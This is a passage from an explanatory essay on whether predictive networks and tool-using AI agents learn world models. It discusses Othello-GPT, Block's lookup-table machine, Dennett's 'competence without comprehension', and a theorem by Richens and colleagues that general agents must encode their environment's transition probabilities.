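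In the larger test, the researchers gave the network two force readings from every system. The masses stay constant within a system, so a network that had learned the inverse-square law could have worked out the remaining forces from those readings, even if the orbit revealed almost nothing about the planet's mass because the sun is so much heavier.

The network's difficulty may have come partly from its inputs. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network began training with neighbouring positions represented as unrelated symbols. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of these positions and could not use it to compute distances accurately. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to teach them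 to cope with small errors.

What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the results were reversed. A standard approximation helps to explain this:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that receives two positions has everything on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, so it has to compute the acceleration to predict well. Because acceleration is force divided by mass, this is nearly the same as computing the force. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, and its predictions were more accurate.

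Training on prediction therefore led the network to Kepler's account rather than Newton's when it had enough context to use either. An ellipse is still a real model of the orbit, but it gives no information about forces in other problems. The view that prediction produces world models needs qualifying, since the most useful representation for prediction may not be the one that explains the most. Liu and colleagues' probes also show only that the short-context network encodes the force, not that it could apply Newton's law to a new task.

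### Accurate prediction from local rules

A game described by Vafa, Chen and colleagues shows that a good predictor may need to represent very little. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, without recording any moves, makes a legal choice in more than 99 per cent of positions. It can fail only once a column is full. A test of single moves would therefore make the program look almost perfect, although it contains no information about the board.

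Something similar may happen in Othello, where different boards can allow the same legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues further trained existing Othello networks to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same next moves as the true board. The networks had recovered enough of the board for the task they had learned. A new task, such as working out which player has more discs, might depend on the squares they got wrong.

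Accurate predictions can also come from many rules that each cover a few cases. Researchers found that Othello-GPT contains a rule that updates particular squares when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the model track how far the game has gone and favour moves common near the end, such as those on the edge. Enough of these rules can cover almost every position in the training data.

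Local rules can amount to a world model, because many small rules may together keep an accurate record of the board. The difference appears in situations the rules don't cover. After a random detour, a network that has learned only which turns usually follow one another on efficient routes has no useful rule, whereas a network with a map can plan again from the new intersection.

### Concepts, states and principles

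In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that a single model can contain several kinds of understanding alongside mechanisms that involve none. They count something as understanding when it connects items that would otherwise be separate, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding.

The first is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

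State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and, in its more demanding form, updating those facts as the situation changes. The main example is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact rule. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with a small network that learned to add two numbers, divide by 113 and give the remainder. For 55 and 71, which add up to 126, the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

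Researchers examined the network and found that it treated each number as a rotation around a circle. A full turn represents 113, so a total of 126 automatically ends up at 13. The network combined the rotations for a and b, then gave each possible answer c the score

score(c) = ∑ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summing over five values of k

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. Larger values of k separate neighbouring answers better, but also give high scores to some answers that are far off. The sum of the five cosines is clearly highest at the right answer.

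The network found a general method, but it had only one layer and learned nothing else. Its training also penalised large parameters, which favoured a compact method over a memorised table. Claude 3.5 does ordinary addition using several rougher methods that run in parallel. For 36 + 59, one path estimates a sum of around 92 and another works out that the last digit is 5, which together give 95.

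Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to general rules. In one experiment they review, researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

The mechanisms can also compete. Some models contain a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other circuits respond to whether the content is plausible, so a model may reject a valid argument because its premises are absurd. Even broad success on a test therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced the answers, and Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such success is less reason to trust a model than to trust a person.

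### Whether a world model is enough

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that even an accurate world model falls short of human understanding. They define a world model as a representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They do not claim that AI systems are incapable of understanding.

Their main example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. The operator sets up 641 dominoes as the input and pushes the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a particular line of dominoes falls, but with 641 that line stays standing. A system that tracks every domino can explain this only by saying that no neighbouring domino fell, and so on back to the first push, while the informative explanation is that 641 is prime.

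Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematics and physics. Someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can also picture electrons moving in the fixed orbits of Niels Bohr's atomic theory without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms give off light only at particular frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that a person who doesn't know this has not understood the theory as the solution to a problem.

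Gupta and Pruthi reject the reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. They argue that if states can be as abstract as one likes, adding another state can repair any failure of the account, and no evidence could count against it.

That answer challenges the general claim that understanding is always a matter of having the right states, but not a claim about a particular network. Researchers could use a probe to look for a representation of primality, alter it and check whether the network's predictions about the dominoes change, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. The network could also use such a representation to predict at once that 643 dominoes, another prime number, would leave the line standing and that 645 would not.

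The domino example shows that tracking states is different from grasping a principle, but Beckmann and Queloz already make that distinction. The physics example is harder to accommodate. A language model could well represent the problem Bohr was trying to solve, but it could predict how electrons behave in his theory without doing so. If understanding a theory includes knowing what problem it was meant to solve, then accurate prediction within the theory is not sufficient for understanding it.

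This matters less for an agent that issues refunds, which mainly needs information about what a refund does and when the rules allow one. Information about why a rule exists could still help when a customer requests something the rules do not cover.

### Tools in unfamiliar settings

An agent's tool calls change its surroundings, so a world model for tool use must include the effects of those calls. If an agent has such a model, a probe should be able to read whether a customer's order is still open, and changing that internal state should change which tool the agent calls next. No experiment has connected the tool-call vector with anything like the state of an order, so the vector is not evidence of such a model.

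The detour test would be easy to adapt to agents that use tools. Software could occasionally replace an agent's call with a different permitted one, such as a change of delivery address instead of a cancellation, and show the agent the result. An agent that tracks the order should notice that it is still open and cancel it. An agent that relies on familiar sequences of calls would be more likely to carry on as if the cancellation had gone through. Some customer-service agents already make this mistake after the system refuses an action.

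The Manhattan and Othello results suggest that training on varied actions, including poor ones, would help more than training on more examples of efficient work. They also suggest that ordinary success rates would be a poor guide to reliability, since the network trained on shortest routes seemed almost perfect until it had to take a detour.

If Beckmann and Queloz are right about the mixture of mechanisms, a single model's results should also vary from task to task. An agent might accurately track an order through several unexpected changes but accept a zero from a broken calculator because a habit of copying tool results overrides its representation of the boxes and screws.

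## Whether reliable general behaviour requires a model of the world

The network trained on random walks through Manhattan completed nearly every route, even with frequent detours, although its street map was incoherent. An agent can therefore have some success without an accurate world model. Whether it could succeed reliably at a wide range of tasks without one is partly a question of logic. Philosophers discussed this question long before language models existed, and a theorem published in 2025 partly answers it.

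### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's conversation but had no intelligence. He was arguing against an idea behind the Turing test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person types.

A person can type only a finite number of things in an hour. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's second sentence, it keeps only the conversations that match the three lines so far, and so on.

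The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every joke and argument in advance. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the player is good at chess. Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

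The list would be too long to build. Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That claim could be amended to require that a system reply sensibly without such an explosion in size. Block answers that this concedes his point, since the new condition concerns what happens inside the system.

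Size matters more for real systems. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ contexts of 100 tokens, so no language model can store a separate reply for each. It has to treat many contexts alike, whether through a world model or looser rules. Block's argument shows that sensible replies don't logically guarantee intelligence, but gives no reason to think language models work like his machine.

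A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough behavioural test could still distinguish intelligent systems from unintelligent ones.

### Competence without comprehension

Block's machine is imaginary, but skilled behaviour without understanding also occurs in nature. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett describes the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more food. Natural selection produced this behaviour, so the chick does not need to understand why it helps.

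Dennett finds the same pattern in computing. Before Alan Turing's work, "computers" were people who did calculations, and many had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that they did not need to know what arithmetic was, because a machine can do sums perfectly by following simple rules for manipulating symbols. Dennett calls such cases "competence without comprehension".

The chick and the adding machine each do one kind of thing. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks claimed much more generally that all intelligent behaviour could arise without internal representations, because the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent can keep checking its surroundings and reacting to them. For example, a customer-service agent could look up an order before every step instead of keeping track of it internally.

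An agent can learn the current state of the world by checking it, but not how an action will change it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve many different goals must have information about how its actions will change the world.

### Environment, goals and failure rate

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), or P for short. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximation of these probabilities. This definition requires more than the board representation in Othello-GPT, which recorded the current state but not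 how it would change.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action immediately, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and the agent can also be allowed to choose between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can deal with a faulty machine by repairing it, which takes several steps that must all succeed, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

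The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could achieve. If the best possible robot would deal with the fault 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem's only other assumption about the agent's design or training is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

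### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals, much as one might offer a gambler bets to find out what he believes. Suppose a lift comes with probability 0.7 each time the robot presses the button. The robot must press the button on ten separate occasions, and it can aim either for the lift to come at most k times or for it to come more than k times. The two options require different first actions, so the robot's first action reveals its choice. The robot cannot influence whether the lift comes, so its best choice is the more likely option.

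| k | Lift comes at most k times | Lift comes more than k times | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A perfect agent switches options at k = 7, and 7/10 is the lift's true probability. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose an option that is only half as likely as the other, so it could switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole set of probabilities. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, not its activations.

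If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with N tries has depth n = 2N + 1, because each try adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is √(0.5/45), about 0.11, with 25 tries (n = 51), and √(0.5/180), about 0.05, with 100 tries (n = 201), so four times as many tries halve the bound. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at a depth of 2,001, its behaviour still reveals the probability to within 0.05.

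Richens and colleagues argue that an older and better-known result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), proves much less than it seems to about whether controlling a system requires a model of it. The theorem shows only that the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and a controller that gave the same response in every state would count as a "model" too.

They also tested a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well. With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. However, these agents had learned explicit models and used them to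 plan. The experiment shows that a model an agent already has can be recovered from its choices, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

### Immediate goals and single tool calls

An agent does not need a world model to be perfect at every goal it must achieve in the next step. Richens and colleagues prove in their second theorem that nobody can work out any of the environment's probabilities, even roughly, from such an agent's choices.

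Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. Suppose the robot has to be upstairs at the next step and can try the lift or an escalator. It should choose the lift whether their chances of success are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8, respectively. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then perfect, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probabilities for those effects. In less extreme environments, the choices show which action is best, but that is not enough to predict what will happen.

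Choosing a single tool call is often a problem of this kind. To answer a question about today's weather, an agent needs to know that a search is more likely to help than a calculator, but not how often searches succeed. Even a perfect score on tests of single calls would therefore be weak evidence of a world model. An agent deciding whether a search is worth the time or money it takes also needs to know how much the search would improve its chances.

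Long tasks more often require such knowledge. If a search fails, the agent may have to choose between trying again and following another plan with several uncertain steps, and the better choice depends on how likely each is to succeed. But a long task is not necessarily deep in the theorem's sense. Time horizons measure how long tasks take people, and an agent might complete some long tasks by following a familiar routine. The theorem requires success at many different goals, including choices between alternatives whose probabilities are close.

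### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem does not cover agents that choose at random, as a language model does when it samples its output, or environments that an agent cannot fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

For randomised agents, the failure rate must be below 0.5, because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a fair coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the lift. Below 0.5, the agent has to favour the better option whenever the difference between the two is large enough. The bound is looser than for agents that do not randomise. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 rather than 0.11 with 25 tries, and 0.08 rather than 0.05 with 100.

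Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Instead of a count over ten presses, the robot could choose between the lift coming several times in a row and the lift failing one or more times in a row. A perfect robot would prefer three successes to one failure, because 0.7³ is 0.34 and the chance of a failure is 0.30. It would prefer one failure to four successes, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. These two choices alone show that the lift comes with a probability between 0.68 and 0.72.

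The extension to hidden states gives little guidance about a customer-service agent that has to find out, within a reasonable time, what a customer wants. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent could achieve one without being able to tell. The agent also has unlimited time, and by moving at random it will eventually reach every state it needs. Its only real decision is the first one, between the two options. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need the hidden probabilities at all, and a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

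### How far the theorem reaches deployed agents

Deployed language models do not meet several of the theorem's conditions. Many of their actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund, are irreversible, whereas the theorem requires a way back to every state. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, but the software and people these models deal with change over time.

The failure rate is an even bigger obstacle, because the limit on it must hold for every goal the proof uses, not just on average. For example, the small Qwen model that attempted each business task twenty times never completed about a tenth of them. If those tasks were possible, its failure rate on them was close to 1, and the theorem would imply nothing about a set of goals that included them. The experiment with 20 states suggests that a low average failure rate may be enough in practice, but that environment was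 tiny.

The proof needs success on only about n specially chosen goals, so researchers could try a similar test with a language agent. They could give it a search tool that fails 30 per cent of the time, let it use the tool for a while, and then offer it tasks that succeed only if the tool works more than a certain number of times. They could infer the failure rate it was acting on from the threshold at which its choice changed.

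An agent could meet every condition of the theorem and still act as if a rare outcome never happened. If an outcome has a probability of 0.01, the error bound at n = 201 and δ = 0.1 is also about 0.01. This limits what the theorem can show about reliability, because a fault that occurs once in a hundred calls may be a serious one, such as paying a refund twice.

### A lookup table passes too

Suppose engineers worked out the best action for every goal up to depth n, in every state and at every stage of progress, and stored the results in a table. A robot that looked up its actions in this table would have a failure rate of zero. If offered the ten presses of the lift button, it would switch options at k = 7, and anyone could read off the probability of 0.7 from that switch.

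The theorem therefore applies to this table as much as to an agent that reasons about lifts. The table encodes the probabilities because the engineers used them to fill it in, but the robot never calculates or predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Block's machine is compatible with their theorem because good enough performance guarantees that the information is present, but it may be there only because someone else worked out the answers.

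The theorem also weakens Brooks's claim less than it first appears to. It shows that a generally capable agent must have information about the effects of its actions, but not that the agent keeps this information in a separate internal representation. In a neural network, the information could be spread across many parameters in a form that no simple probe could read.

Limited memory makes it more likely that an agent has a usable model. Cifuentes points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The experimental environment, by contrast, had at most 500 outcomes with nonzero probability (20 states × 5 actions × 5 outcomes). A system with limited memory could hardly store an answer for every goal, but it could store these probabilities and work out the answers from them. This argument is not part of the theorem, and it is weaker when an agent meets only a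 few kinds of goal, because a few local rules may then be enough.

### The functionalist reply

Many people feel that a system with a usable world model might still lack understanding. Functionalists disagree, because they define a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, if a system's information about the lift comes from experience, changes with new evidence and guides its choices in new situations, then the system understands the lift and nothing further is missing.

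Functionalists disagree about whether a lookup table can have a mind. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a modern version of Block's machine. A computer replaces a person's brain and, for each pattern of signals from the senses, looks up the body's next movement in a vast set of spreadsheets, so the body behaves exactly as it did before. Mainstream functionalists say this system has no mind because its internal organisation is nothing like a brain's, while input-output functionalists say it has one because it connects the same inputs to the same outputs. Pelczar defends the input-output view for thought and a weaker version of it for consciousness, but he thinks it is too early to judge whether current language models are cognitive agents.

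Dennett's intentional stance offers a more practical standard. As *The Singleton Fallacy* explains, people attribute beliefs and desires to a system when simpler descriptions do not explain its behaviour well enough. People normally explain what a chainsaw does by the function of its parts, and say that it "doesn't want to start" only when that explanation is inadequate. For an agent that handles many unexpected requests, a description in terms of its beliefs about an order may be the only one short enough to be useful.

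Dennett also argues that the more a system can do, the less persuasive it is to insist that it comprehends nothing, and he did not mean "competence without comprehension" as a permanent verdict on machines. Living cells consist of proteins that understand nothing, and he sees no reason why comprehension should be the one ability that cannot be built from such parts. He expects comprehension to come in degrees, so the cuckoo chick's lack of insight does not show that a far more capable system has none.

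The functionalist reply is most convincing for the functional and world-model senses of understanding, which concern what a system can do and what information it uses, and much more controversial for conscious comprehension. It also does not settle which internal organisation is right, which matters in practice for systems of limited size. If the lift deteriorates and comes only 40 per cent of the time, a system that stores the probability can correct one number and will then choose well for every goal that involves the lift, whereas a table needs a new entry for every goal whose best action has changed.

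The main theorem doesn't cover such changes, because it assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting in this way takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Researchers could therefore learn more about an agent by changing how its tools behave and measuring how much new experience it needs before all its related choices improve. A table with entries for every possible change would also pass this test, but, like Block's list of conversations, it would be impossible to build.
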